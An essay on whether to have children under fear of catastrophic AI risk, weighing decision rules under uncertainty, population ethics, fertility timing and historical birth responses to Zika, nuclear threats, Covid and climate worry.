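Some people in AI safety worry more about the time a child would take from their work. A contributor to the 2022 online discussion gave this as part of his reason for not having a second child. He had raised his estimate of the chance that the AI he feared would arrive by 2040 from 30% to more than 70%. He thought the decision depended largely on whether a parent was working to reduce the danger and whether a child would seriously interfere with that work, and he believed both were true in his case. Another contributor, who had spent four years at a research institute known for its pessimism about AI, was having a child that year.

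Invented numbers help to show why they might disagree. Suppose that a thousand people work on the problem for ten years and together lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. On average, each worker lowers it by 1 in 100,000. If one of them works a year less because she becomes a parent, the chance of extinction rises by one in a million. That added risk is trivial for her own child, who faces a larger one from car travel while growing up. But eight billion people share the risk, so the expected loss is 8,000 lives.

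One person's effect on the probability of catastrophe is tiny, but it applies to so many people that it could still matter. The calculation is open to doubt for other reasons. It uses the average worker's contribution to estimate what the field would lose without her, though an employer can often hire someone nearly as good. Nobody knows whether a thousand researchers would lower the risk by one percentage point or by none, and some safety research may speed up the technology it is meant to control. For nearly everyone outside the field, the loss is close to zero anyway, since a nurse, for example, does not make AI any safer by staying childless.

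Giving up a family also affects the person who gives it up. In the example, parenthood takes up one year of work in ten. If a researcher who badly wanted children became so unhappy without them that she left the field a year early, her sacrifice would have gained no working time. That seems quite possible in a job spent thinking about how everyone might die. But parents burn out too, and any demanding work is hard to do while caring for a baby who doesn't sleep. If the next two or three years are the ones that matter, a new parent would have the least time and energy for work during those years.

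Some parents say a child gives them a stronger reason to protect the future, and Kinder's reaction to the warnings suggests the same. This could lead someone who otherwise wouldn't have worked on the problem to start. It is less likely to help someone who already works on it full time, and fear for one's child can make it harder to think. Nobody seems to have measured whether parents in this field do more or less good than their childless colleagues. The case for remaining childless is strongest for the few people whose work would be hard to replace and who don't much mind not having children, and it weakens quickly for everyone else.

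### If many people refuse

One objection Rachels answers is that disaster would follow if nobody had children. This is a weak objection to one couple's choice, since disaster would also follow if everybody became a dentist. But large numbers of people are in fact having fewer children, and the effects on others are easy to predict.

According to Oliver, the average woman in England and Wales now has 1.39 children, while a steady population needs 2.1. At that rate, each generation is about two-thirds the size of the one before, and a hundred people of grandparents' age have about 44 grandchildren. Those grandchildren will have to pay for pensions and hospitals and do much of the physical work of caring for the old, unless migrants or machines do it. Spears, Kuruc and colleagues also point to a shortage of workers in a shrinking population. Kuruc (2026) argues that this shortage would hurt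 the environment too, because clean technology depends on inventors and public money. The Aspen Economic Strategy Group (2026), summarising his paper, adds that younger people tend to care more about protecting the environment, so an ageing society may become less willing to act.

These economists often work together, and several of them wrote *Is Less Really More?*, so their papers don't count as independent support for one another. *Is Less Really More?* also acknowledges that children are expensive at first, so higher birth rates would lower average income for decades before the new generation started work. A baby born in 2027 will pay little tax before the late 2040s. For someone who expects AI either to kill everyone or to do most of the work by then, the pension argument gives almost no reason to have a child.

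It would also be inconsistent to dismiss one child's emissions as negligible and then insist that the country needs her taxes. Both effects are small, but they add up when millions of couples make the same choice.

The people closest to the decision have much more at stake. Rieder's wife, for example, wanted a big family, so she bears much of the burden of her husband's ethics. Similarly, a husband who always wanted children loses something enormous if his wife concludes that AI rules them out, and his loss is certain, while the danger is not. His loss doesn't give him a right to a child, since she would have to carry it, but it does mean she owes him an honest account of her reasons, early enough for him to decide how to respond.

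Existing children have interests too, and these count in full even on a strict person-affecting view. A brother or sister can be company for sixty years and share the care of ageing parents. If a catastrophe killed the parents but not the children, two might manage better than one. But a second child takes money and attention from the first, and some parents have little of either to spare.

### Whether humanity must continue

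If everyone refused to have children, humanity would die out. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought people have a duty to prevent this. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that humans are the only beings we know of who can take responsibility for what they do, so morality would disappear if we did. He therefore proposed a new rule that nobody may act in a way that destroys the possibility of genuine human life in the future.

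Jonas thought we have a duty to make sure that humanity continues to exist, but that we do not owe it to the unborn, who have no right to be created. The duty includes having children, though not for each individual. A couple who stay childless do not endanger humanity as long as enough others have children. Jonas allowed people to gamble with their own lives for a good enough reason, but never with the existence of humankind. A company that accepts a 10% chance of killing everyone clearly violates this rule.

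One objection to Jonas is that he never explains why it would be bad for a universe without people to lack morality, when nobody would be there to act wrongly or suffer from it. Readers can test their own view by imagining that everyone freely decides not to have children, and the last people die of old age over the next 120 years or so.

On one view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths that bring it about, so there would be nothing wrong with an ending that involved neither. Narveson held a view of this kind. Others think the absence of people afterwards is a further loss. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes", because of all the happiness it would prevent. Others regret the unfinished science or, like Jonas, the end of the only moral beings we know about. Parfit compared peace,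 a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everybody. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, even though the second war kills only 1% more of humanity.

Benatar thinks it would be better if humans no longer existed, but he opposes killing anyone and wants people to stop having children instead. The last generation would still suffer, because they would age with nobody younger to grow food, run hospitals or sit with the dying. Someone who thinks extinction matters only because of its effects on existing people can therefore object to everyone suddenly ceasing to have children, while accepting a decline slow enough for each generation to look after the one before.

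The disagreement has little bearing on whether one couple should have a child. About 130 million babies are born each year, and one more does not noticeably improve humanity's chances of survival. But if a catastrophe left only a few thousand survivors, other people would have a strong stake in whether a couple had a child, and Jonas's duty would fall on nearly everyone able to have one.

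## Choosing when the probabilities cannot be pinned down, and whether to wait

Weinberg's Tay-Sachs carriers know that each of their children has a 25% chance of inheriting the disease, but nobody can be as sure of the chance that a child born in 2027 will have a very bad life after a catastrophe. The running case's figure of 1% is invented, and a well-informed critic could replace it with 0.1% or 10% without making an obvious mistake.

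Decision theorists say the carriers are deciding under *risk*, because they know the possible outcomes and the probability of each. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* suggests that "decision-making under known probabilities" might be a better name. People decide under *uncertainty* when they know what could happen but not how likely it is. *Deep uncertainty* is the severe form, in which the evidence does not support any single probability.

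Even under deep uncertainty, some probabilities can be ruled out. Someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of dying out next year is almost certainly wrong, even though nobody can say what the right figure is. The probabilities of most things that could happen to a child can also be estimated in the ordinary way. Parents in Denmark, for example, can look up the share of children there who die before the age of five, and that figure will be roughly right for their own child. Only the risk of catastrophe has to be guessed, but it could be large enough to determine whether they should have a child.

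### Nine versions of the running case

One way to find out how much the guesses matter is to vary them. Let $d$ be the chance of sudden death at ten and $v$ the chance of a very bad life, which is again worth minus 1,000 units. Compared with an ordinary life of 80 units, dying at ten loses 70 and the very bad life loses 1,080, so the child's expected welfare is:

$$W = 80 - 70d - 1080v$$

In the next table, a couple who go by expected welfare may have the child if $W$ is above zero. A couple who use maximin compare only the worst outcomes. The last column is for a couple with a precautionary threshold, who decide against having the child if the chance of a very bad life is above 0.5%, whatever the other outcomes are.

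| Chance of death at ten | Chance of a very bad life | Expected welfare | By expected welfare | By maximin | By a 0.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 78.2 | allowed | ruled out | allowed |
| 10% | 0.1% | 71.9 | allowed | ruled out | allowed |
| 50% | 0.1% | 43.9 | allowed | ruled out | allowed |
| 1% | 1% | 68.5 | allowed | ruled out | ruled out |
| 10% | 1% | 62.2 | allowed | ruled out | ruled out |
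| 50% | 1% | 34.2 | allowed | ruled out | ruled out |
| 1% | 10% | −28.7 | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
| 10% | 10% | −35 | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
| 50% | 10% | −63 | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |

Raising the chance of sudden death from 1% to 50% changes none of the verdicts, but raising the chance of a very bad life changes the verdicts in two of the three columns. A threshold of 2% or 3% would give the same verdicts as expected welfare in every row, so the threshold makes a difference only if it is strict.

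A strict threshold is hard to apply consistently. If the ordinary chance of a very bad life is already 1% or 2%, a limit of 0.5% on the total would rule out nearly every birth, even in the safest countries. The couple could apply the limit only to the danger that AI adds, but then they would have to explain why a life of misery under a dictator should count and one from depression should not, when both would be equally bad for the child.

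### Why maximin rules out every birth

The probability of a terrible life plays no part in maximin, so the rule always favours having no child. This was true in 1700 and 1990, and it would still be true in a peaceful century with AI fully under control.

Häyry, in *A rational cure for prereproductive stress syndrome*, accepts this conclusion, though most people would take it as proof that something is wrong with maximin. He accepts it because he also thinks it is wrong to cause avoidable suffering, and every child suffers at some point. He cites people who have sued their parents or doctors for "wrongful life" as evidence that some people judge their own lives to be worse than never existing. His practical proposal is only that counsellors could tell people who feel pressed to have children that at least one philosopher thinks it is all right not to.

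Looking back at that paper in *Are some controversial views in bioethics Juvenalian satire without irony?*, Häyry (2022) restates his principle as minimising the probability of the greatest harm. This is a different rule from maximin. The two agree about whether to have a child at all, but not about when. If a couple could have a child in a dangerous decade or a safer one, the worst outcome would be the same in both, so maximin would give them no reason to wait, but minimising the probability of that outcome would.

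The economist John Harsanyi made the classic case against maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). His example is someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the better job, he has to fly, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, he must stay in New York however safe the plane is and however much he wants the other job. By the same reasoning, he could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married. Harsanyi thinks maximin's basic error is to make behaviour depend entirely on an unlikely event, no matter how small its probability.

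The man in New York is risking only his own life. We should be somewhat stricter when we risk a child's, but not so strict that parents could never drive a two-year-old to the beach.

John Rawls, who made maximin famous, meant it only for choices that meet three conditions, which *Be Fruitful, but Do Not Multiply* sets out. The probabilities must be impossible to know, or extremely insecure; the person choosing must care very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees; and the other options must have possible outcomes that are extremely bad. The paper argues that parents who believe in a traditional Hell meet all three. It assigns minus 1,000 to having a child who goes to Hell, plus 1,000 to having one who goes to Heaven, and minus 10 to staying childless. Since the parents can't know where their child would go, the paper concludes that they should stay childless.

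For a couple worried about AI, the probabilities are insecure and the worst outcome is terrible, but the condition about gains is not met. Maximin guarantees them only a life without children, and people who long for a child care a great deal about doing better than that. An ordinary good life is also more than a trivial gain for those who think a child's happiness counts in favour of having her. *Be Fruitful, but Do Not Multiply* can set such gains aside because Hell is eternal, and it suggests that poverty and war need not rule out having children because the soul outlasts them. The nearest equivalent in the AI debate would be a machine that kept people alive indefinitely to hurt them, which is among the least likely of the futures people fear.

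### Precaution with conditions attached

A milder principle, common in climate ethics, is roughly that when the probabilities are uncertain, we must not risk a realistically possible catastrophe if we can avoid it with relatively little sacrifice (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024, *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*).

The word "realistically" excludes disasters that are merely imagined. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that Henry Shue, who writes on climate justice, calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement". A lasting dictatorship run with the help of AI probably meets it, but it is doubtful whether a machine that enjoys torture does.

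Because the principle applies only when people would give up little by avoiding the danger, it applies differently to different couples. If two people have never much wanted children, even a rather small chance that a child would have a terrible life could reasonably be enough to decide against having one. If they have wanted children since they were young, they would have to give up something central to their lives, and they can no longer rely on the principle to decide. Steigleder and colleagues make a similar complaint about climate policy. They say the principle is supposed to spare people from weighing risks, but the remedies have serious drawbacks and risks of their own, so people have to weigh them anyway.

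Putting catastrophe first also creates a logical difficulty. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2025) considers the rule that we should reject whichever of two options is more likely to end in catastrophe, and that neither is ruled out if they are equally likely to. He proves that this conflicts with the very modest principle that moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one improves an option. Suppose a couple could have a child in either of two years, with a 1% chance of a very bad life in each. A child born in the first year would probably have a dull life but might have a wonderful one, and for a child born in the second those odds are reversed. Under the modest principle, the couple should choose the second year, but under the precautionary rule they may choose either, because the chance of catastrophe is the same.

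Stewart shows that such conflicts persist even when people can't compare all the probabilities or values involved, contrary to what the rule's defenders had hoped. As he acknowledges, a defender could drop the clause about equal chances and let other considerations break ties, which would fix this example. But if the better year carried one extra chance in a billion of catastrophe, the rule would still require a couple to give up a far better prospect to avoid that extra risk.

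### A range in place of one number

A couple who don't believe in any single probability can use all the probabilities they find credible. Philosophers call this having *imprecise probabilities*. The couple might put the chance of a very bad life between 0.1% and 10%, then calculate the child's expected welfare at every point in that range.

If the result is positive for every probability in the set, or negative for every one, the uncertainty does not matter. When the results are mixed, the choice can depend on the decision rule. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues) compares three rules, all of which exclude an option if another has greater expected value on every probability in the set. *Maximality* allows any option that no other option beats in this way, so a couple may have the child or not. *Gamma-maximin*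 requires the option whose lowest expected value is highest, which here means having no child. *E-admissibility* allows any option that is best on at least one of the probabilities, and it agrees with maximality when there are only two options.

| Chance of death at ten | Chance of a very bad life | Child's expected welfare | Under maximality | Under gamma-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 50% | 0.1% to 1% | 34.2 to 78.2 | have the child | have the child |
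| 1% to 10% | 0.1% to 10% | −35 to 78.2 | either | no child |
| 1% to 50% | 0.1% to 10% | −63 to 78.2 | either | no child |
| 10% to 50% | 8% to 12% | −84.6 to −13.4 | no child | no child |

"Have the child" here assumes that the child's happiness is a reason to create her, and it leaves out the effects on other people. For someone who accepts the procreation asymmetry but thinks happiness can offset misery, it means "may have the child".

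The top row covers nearly the whole range of estimates of the extinction risk, from 1% to Irving's 50%, and the verdict is the same throughout. A couple can therefore be almost completely unsure whether AI will kill everyone and still know what follows for the child. They do need to be fairly confident that a life of lasting misery is unlikely, because uncertainty about that would leave them without an answer.

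Maximality can seem too permissive, since a wide enough range of probabilities allows almost any choice. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks people who reject ranges, or reject maximality, to explain why. One answer is that a couple must do something, and whatever they choose will suit some probabilities better than others. This is true, but it doesn't show that they had a precise probability in mind, because people can choose without one.

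Gamma-maximin is more cautious, though much less extreme than maximin, because it considers the worst credible probability and not just the worst outcome. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two motives for this sort of caution. Some people are pessimistic because they can't assign sharp probabilities, while others give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the probabilities. A couple can find out which applies to them by imagining they knew for certain that their child's chance of a very bad life was 1%. If they would then be willing to have a child, the uncertainty was holding them back. If they would still be unwilling, more research into AI risk probably won't help them unless it lowers the figure.

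### Effects that nobody can foresee

Parents can't predict how their child's life will go, or how her existence will affect other people in the long run. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC, who spares a pregnant woman. Sparing her seems obviously good, but she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman argued that anything that affects who gets born has consequences that spread for centuries, and that we can foresee only a tiny fraction of them. If the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, we hardly ever know whether we have done right. Philosophers call this problem *cluelessness*, and having a child is an especially clear example of it.

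Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in 2016 that some of this ignorance is harmless. A couple have no more reason to expect that their great-granddaughter will start a war than that she will prevent one, so the two possibilities cancel out. Greaves is more worried about *complex cluelessness*, in which there are real reasons to expect effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. One more person will probably pay taxes, have ideas, and eat thousands of animals. That person's descendants may help to build a better civilisation or a worse one. These considerations do not cancel out, because there is separate evidence for each.

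Complex cluelessness is a serious problem for a couple who hold the total view and want to count all the effects of having a child. Suppose their daughter's own life would be worth 62.2 units in expectation, and their credible estimates for all her effects on other people, over all future time, run from minus 1,000 to plus 1,000. The total then runs from about minus 940 to plus 1,060, and her own welfare has almost no influence on whether it is positive. Under maximality, they may either have her or not.

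Most prospective parents want to know something narrower, whether their child would have a good life and whether she could reasonably complain about having been born. She would live over the next eighty years or so, in a country they know, and they can learn a good deal about what her life would be like from the lives of similar people. What her descendants do in the year 2500 does not affect how her life goes. So cluelessness about distant effects gives parents no reason to think they are equally clueless about their child.

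A strict consequentialist will reply that this only answers an easier question, and that we can't ignore most of the consequences just because they are hard to estimate. But staying childless also changes who meets whom, and therefore who will be born, for the rest of human history. If nobody can estimate these consequences, they count against childlessness as much as against having a child.

### Uncertainty about morality itself

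Someone who knew every probability could still be unsure whether Benatar, McMahan or a supporter of the total view is right. This is *moral uncertainty*, or uncertainty about which moral theory is correct. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that we should often treat it much as we treat uncertainty about facts. To do this, we multiply an act's value according to each theory we find credible by our confidence in that theory, then add up the results.

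A woman considering the running case might reason as follows. Her confidence in each view is invented, and so is the score for Benatar's.

| View | Her confidence in it | Value of having the child | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 30% | 62.2 | 18.7 |
| Asymmetry, with happiness offsetting misery | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Asymmetry, with only misery counting | 20% | −10 | −2 |
| Benatar's anti-natalism | 10% | −100 | −10 |

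The total is about 6.7, so she should lean towards having the child. If she scored Benatar's view at minus 200 instead, the total would be about minus 3.3 and she should lean the other way. The most common objection to the method is that she can't work out which score to use from Benatar's books, because he doesn't measure the harm of existence in the units that a supporter of the total view uses to measure its value. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think that some theories do share a scale. For those that don't, they suggest adjusting the scores so that each theory's verdicts vary by the same amount on average. That prevents a theory from having more influence just because its scores are larger, though the choice of adjustment is also open to dispute.

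Theories with very high stakes can also dominate the calculation. In 2017 Greaves and Ord showed that when a choice affects enough people, someone who maximises expected moral value will follow the total view, or a critical-level view, even if she thinks it is probably false. This happens because the stakes on these views grow with every person added, while on rivals such as the average view they don't, so large enough numbers outweigh her low confidence.

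If the woman counts only the child, 1% confidence in the total view adds just 0.6 units to the case for having it. If she also counts descendants, and humanity has a thousand safe and happy generations ahead, with one birth adding one life to each, then the same 1% adds 800 units, far more than everything in the table. Hardly anyone will think that a woman who is 99% sure the total view is false should have a baby for the sake of people a thousand generations away, and some philosophers conclude that the method must be wrong. Others, such as Elizabeth Harman, reject the whole approach because they hold that what we ought to do depends on which moral theory is true. On their view, a person who acts wrongly is not excused by having hedged sensibly among false theories.

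A simpler way to handle moral uncertainty is to look for an option that can't be wrong. *Liberal Utilitarianism* argues that existence may or may not be bad but nonexistence can't be, and that nobody can wrong a person who never exists, so having no children seems "the safe option, morally". Vance reasoned similarly with his junkyard worker. A couple indeed can't wrong a child they don't have, but they may wrong somebody else. A man who promised his wife children before they married and then refuses when she is thirty-nine has not taken the morally safe option. If a demanding form of utilitarianism might be true, not having a child might also be wrong, at least for people who could easily have one and wouldn't otherwise do as much good.

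### Not knowing what parenthood will be like

The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that people can't rationally decide whether to have a first child in the usual way, by imagining what it would be like. She compares them with Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour, but she doesn't know what it is like to see red until she leaves. Paul thinks holding your own newborn is similar, because nobody can know what it is like beforehand. The experience may also change what a person cares about. A woman who now values travel and quiet may not value them much a year later. To calculate the expected value of parenthood, she would need to know how good it will be for her, and she can only find that out by becoming a parent.

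If Paul is right, estimates of what a child is worth to its parents are as unreliable as estimates of the risk from AI. Paul's argument also applies, up to a point, to remaining childless, since a woman of thirty doesn't know what it is like to be sixty without children.

The usual reply is that we can learn how good something is without knowing what it feels like. A man who has never had kidney stones can be confident that he would hate them, because people who have had them say they did. Parents can describe the exhaustion and the joy of raising children, and psychologists can measure how satisfied parents are. Paul answers that such evidence describes other people, and that choosing by averages means giving up on choosing as yourself. This seems too strict, because a woman can look at evidence about people who resemble her, such as her sister. She may still be uncertain, but Richard Pettigrew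 has shown how to include that uncertainty in an ordinary calculation, by assigning probabilities to how much she would value parenthood just as she does to other unknown facts.

*A rational route to transformative decisions* proposes another way for people who don't want children to justify not having them. It argues that humans feel bad experiences more strongly than good ones, so the worst that parenthood could be is further from neutral than the best. Since nobody knows where in this range their own experience would fall, they should treat every value as equally likely, which makes the average negative. To use invented numbers, if parenthood could be worth anything from minus 10 to plus 6, the average is minus 2. But the values may not be equally likely. If most parents' experiences are close to plus 4, the average can be positive even if the worst case is minus 10. The same reasoning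 would also count against most other new experiences, including friendship. Not wanting children is a much better reason not to have them.

Paul's argument is about the experience of parenthood, which a mother can't know in advance. It doesn't apply to the child's prospects. The chance that her daughter will live under a dictatorship, for example, is hard to estimate but not unknowable in that way.

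### When waiting pays

Waiting for better evidence is a natural response to poor evidence. *Liberal Utilitarianism* describes an easy case in which a couple who conceive now will have a child who suffers pain and discomfort throughout her life, but if they wait a month, their child will not. As Parfit pointed out, the later child will be a different person, but almost everyone thinks the couple should wait. The case is easy because they know what they are waiting for and when it will come, and waiting a month is almost no burden.

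In general, waiting pays if the chance that new information changes the decision, multiplied by the loss this avoids, is greater than the fall in the chance of having a child, multiplied by what having one is worth. If $q$ is the chance that the information changes the decision, $L$ the loss avoided, $f$ the fall in the chance of having a child and $G$ what a child is worth, the condition is:

$$qL > (1-q)fG$$

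The factor $1-q$ is there because lower fertility matters only if the couple still want a child after they have heard the news.

Fertility declines mainly with the woman's age. The French demographer Henri Leridon estimated in 2004 that 75% of women who start trying to conceive at 30, without medical help, will within a year have a conception that leads to a birth. The figure is 66% at 35 and 44% at 40. Within four years, the figures are 91%, 84% and 64%. Dik Habbema and colleagues calculated in 2015 that for a 90% chance of having one child without IVF, a couple should start trying by the time the woman is 32, and for two children, by the time she is 27. With IVF, those ages rise to 35 and 31.

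Suppose a couple wait five years to see whether the danger turns out worse than they thought. The bad news would be that the chance of a very bad life is 10% instead of 1%, which would lower the child's expected welfare to minus 35. If parenthood is worth twenty good years to the couple, having the child would then be worth minus 15 overall, and waiting would let them avoid that loss. If they get no bad news, they keep the numbers from the running case. The table gives the smallest chance of bad news that would make the wait worthwhile.

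| The woman waits | Fall in the chance of a child | If only the parents' gain counts in favour | If the child's 62.2 units count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 30 to 35 | 7 points | 9% | 28% |
| from 35 to 40 | 20 points | 21% | 52% |
| from 30 to 40 | 27 points | 27%, rounding up | 60% |

If she doesn't count the child's happiness as a reason to have the child, a woman of 30 who thinks there is a one in ten chance of such news could therefore reasonably wait five years, but a woman of 35 with the same beliefs shouldn't. On the total view, neither should, because waiting lowers the chance of conceiving, and so the chance that somebody gets to live a good life.

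Freezing eggs preserves some of the chance of having a child later, but less than people often hope. In a 2022 New York University study of 543 women who had returned to use their frozen eggs, 39% had at least one baby as a result. Their average age at freezing was 38. Among women who froze their eggs before 38 and thawed at least twenty, the figure was 70%. Getting twenty eggs often takes more than one round of hormone injections and surgery, and each round usually costs over $10,000 in the United States. If freezing halved the fall in fertility between 35 and 40, the chance of bad news needed to justify waiting would drop from 21% to 12%, not counting the expense and discomfort of freezing.

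Whether to wait depends largely on whether a couple could learn something that would change their decision. Plenty of news about AI will arrive in the next five years, but for a couple who go by expected welfare, news about extinction alone would hardly ever change the decision, because even a 50% chance of sudden death leaves the child's prospects good. Their fertility would decline while they waited for an answer they had no use for. For a couple who follow Weinberg's rule, a rise in the risk of extinction from 10% to 50% would matter a lot, so waiting could be worth more to them.

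### Zika had an end date

Waiting for information, or for a danger to pass, makes most sense when the danger can be expected to fall by a date that scientists can roughly predict. Women who delayed pregnancy during the Zika epidemic could expect this of the danger to their babies. In January 2016, El Salvador's deputy health minister, Eduardo Espinoza, suggested that women avoid becoming pregnant that year and the next. Other governments in the region proposed shorter delays, such as Colombia's six to eight months. An epidemic of this kind ends once enough people are immune, and in July a team at Imperial College London estimated that this one would largely be over within three years. The World Health Organization ended the international emergency in November.

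Even then, the length of the delay mattered. Researchers at Yale calculated in 2016 that if half of women followed the advice, delaying pregnancy by nine months to two years would prevent 17% to 44% of infections during pregnancy. A delay of six months or less would slightly increase infections, because it would move some pregnancies into the peak of the epidemic.

Nobody can give a comparable date for AI. Hubinger's decade ends in 2036, but the danger won't necessarily end with it, and researchers may never announce that they know how to control a superintelligence. A woman of 30 who waited out the decade would be 40. Zika harmed babies whose mothers caught it during pregnancy, so a child conceived after the epidemic was safe from it, but an AI catastrophe would threaten everybody alive at the time, whenever they were born. If it came in 2036, a child born in 2032 would have four good years,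 five fewer than a child born in 2027. Waiting protects a later child only if the couple wait until the danger has passed or until they can see that it is too great to have a child.

The advice about Zika drew strong ethical criticism, much of it about who had to follow it. Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, then the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, said that it ignored how many women and girls cannot control whether or when they become pregnant, especially where sexual violence is common. More than half of pregnancies in Latin America were unintended. El Salvador's government told women to avoid pregnancy while denying many of them the means to do so. It banned abortion without exception, even to save the woman's life, and had imprisoned women who said they had miscarried. The advice also put the burden on women, although men could transmit the virus too and the state was responsible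 for controlling mosquitoes. Waiting two years, until 2018, was a much greater sacrifice for some women than for others. A woman of 22 would lose almost nothing, but a woman of 41 might lose her last chance to have a child.

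## How people decided under earlier threats, and how such decisions go wrong

During the Zika epidemic, Brazil recorded about 120,000 fewer births than demographers had expected, probably because many women postponed or ended pregnancies. Few other threats have had such a clear effect on births. Many people have told pollsters that the threat of nuclear war or climate change makes them reluctant to have children, but researchers have rarely checked whether those people went on to have them.

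### Births under the threat of nuclear war

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The crisis ended less than a week after the public learned of it, so any effect on conceptions should appear in births the following summer. *Reproductive Behaviour at the End of the World* (Raschky and Wang, 2012) compares US states that were near Cuba or had many military bases, where people had more reason to expect to die in an attack, with other states. Its method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other, which removes any trend all the states share.

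Lawrence (2018), in *We Will Bury You, Part Dva*, gives highlights from a study of births after the Cuban Missile Crisis. According to these, births rose eight to ten months after the crisis in states closer to Cuba and in those with more military installations, but there was no effect on the country as a whole. The published version, *Reproductive behaviour at the end of the world* (2017), instead reports that births fell in the states farther from Cuba. Both descriptions can fit the same data, because the method measures a difference between states, which could come from a rise in the nearer states or a fall in the farther ones.

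Raschky and Wang conclude that people are more likely to conceive when they think they may die soon, and less likely to when they expect to live through the aftermath. This resembles the moral conclusion that a catastrophe people survive is a stronger reason against having a child than sudden extinction is. But few couples are likely to have reasoned this way in under a week. The contraceptive pill had been on sale for only two years, and many pregnancies were unplanned. The army was also moving men. Lawrence mentions that his father went to Florida to prepare for an invasion of Cuba, and such movements could have changed births in the states that stood out.

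Other sudden dangers have had mixed effects on births. Lawrence lists studies in which births rose in Oklahoma County after the 1995 bombing and in New York after Pearl Harbor, but fell after warnings of severe storms. Couples' behavior in a frightening week may have little to do with whether they think it is right to have a child.

The nuclear fear of the early 1980s lasted much longer. In the University of Michigan's annual survey, the share of American high-school seniors who often worried about nuclear war roughly quadrupled between 1976 and 1982, to about three in ten. The psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack asked more than a thousand pupils whether nuclear weapons had influenced their plans for marriage and children, and many said yes. The sample was not random, and nobody seems to have followed the pupils into adulthood. National figures show no mass refusal to have children.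 American women were having about 1.8 children each in 1980 and almost 2.1 in 1990. Part of that rise came from older women who had put off having children, so it doesn't show that the frightened teenagers changed their minds, but a large effect on births would probably have shown up in the figures.

### The baby bust that mostly reversed

*Early assessment of the relationship between the COVID-19 pandemic and births* (Aassve, Cavalli and colleagues, 2021) compared monthly birth rates in 22 high-income countries with what earlier trends predicted. Births fell significantly below the trend in seven of the countries, although some people had expected the lockdowns to cause a baby boom. The falls were largest in Italy (9.1%), Hungary (8.5%), Spain (8.4%) and Portugal (6.6%). The other fifteen countries faced the same virus but had no clear fall.

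Fear for the child is unlikely to explain most of the fall in births, because Covid-19 rarely killed babies. Couples had lost work, nurseries had closed, fertility clinics had stopped treatment, and people who might have met in 2020 did not. The sociologist Philip Cohen found steeper falls in American counties with more cases and in counties where people moved around less, according to Scientific American's *The Pandemic Caused a Baby Bust, Not a Boom*.

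New York City had one of the worst early COVID-19 outbreaks. Dench, Li and colleagues calculated in *Fertility in the Heart of the COVID-19 Storm* that births to the city's residents in the year from March 2020 fell 8.4% more than earlier trends predicted. The fall was 5.5% among mothers born in the United States and 11.4% among mothers born abroad. However, most women who gave birth before December 2020 had conceived before the city shut down. Much of the fall therefore probably came from women who left New York or would otherwise have moved there, rather than from couples who decided against a baby.

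National data support this. The economists Martha Bailey, Janet Currie and Hannes Schwandt found that foreign-born mothers accounted for 60% of the fall in American fertility in 2020. They also found that births to these mothers began to drop in January, too early for the pandemic to have affected conceptions. Births to American-born mothers were 31,000 below trend in 2020 but 71,000 above it in 2021. Scientific American had already reported signs that births were rebounding elsewhere, from pregnancies that began in June 2020, as the first wave ended.

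During the pandemic, people mostly seem to have waited a few months and then had their children, and some had them earlier than they otherwise would have. They could do this because the worst of the uncertainty passed quickly. Their response to such a short disruption is weak evidence about how people would respond to ten years of warnings about AI.

### Climate worry and actual births

Climate change is a better comparison because the worry has lasted for decades and concerns the world a child would grow up in. In 2021 the psychotherapist Caroline Hickman and her colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, including Nigeria, India, Finland and the United States. Climate change made 39% of them hesitant to have children, and 56% agreed that humanity was doomed.

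A year earlier, Matthew Schneider-Mayerson and Kit Ling Leong had published a survey of 607 Americans aged 27 to 45 who already took climate change into account when they thought about having children. About 60% were very or extremely concerned about the carbon footprint of having a child, and over 96% were equally concerned about how their existing or possible children would fare in a changed climate. We can learn from the survey what worries such people, but not how many of them there are. Journalists often quote the second figure as if it described Americans in general.

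*From conception to care*, a systematic review of 59 studies, notes that people who are very concerned about the climate tend to plan on having fewer children, especially in Europe. But intentions often change, and a hesitant nineteen-year-old may have two children by thirty-five. To find out whether worried people actually have fewer children, researchers need to record people's worries first and count their children later.

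Powdthavee, Oswald and Lockwood (2024), in *Are environmental concerns deterring people from having children?*, followed 1,972 childless British adults who had answered questions about the environment between 2012 and 2014. About 24% had a child within the next six years. The study measured their opinions about climate change, their beliefs about their own lifestyles, and their environmentally friendly habits, such as walking short distances and taking fewer flights. People whose habits were one standard deviation greener than average were 2.5 percentage points less likely to have a child. The estimated chance of having a child was 19% for people two standard deviations greener than average and 29% for people two standard deviations less green. The study's headline claim that unconcerned people are about 50% more likely to become parents comes from this comparison, but only 58 of the 1,972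 people were that far from the average.

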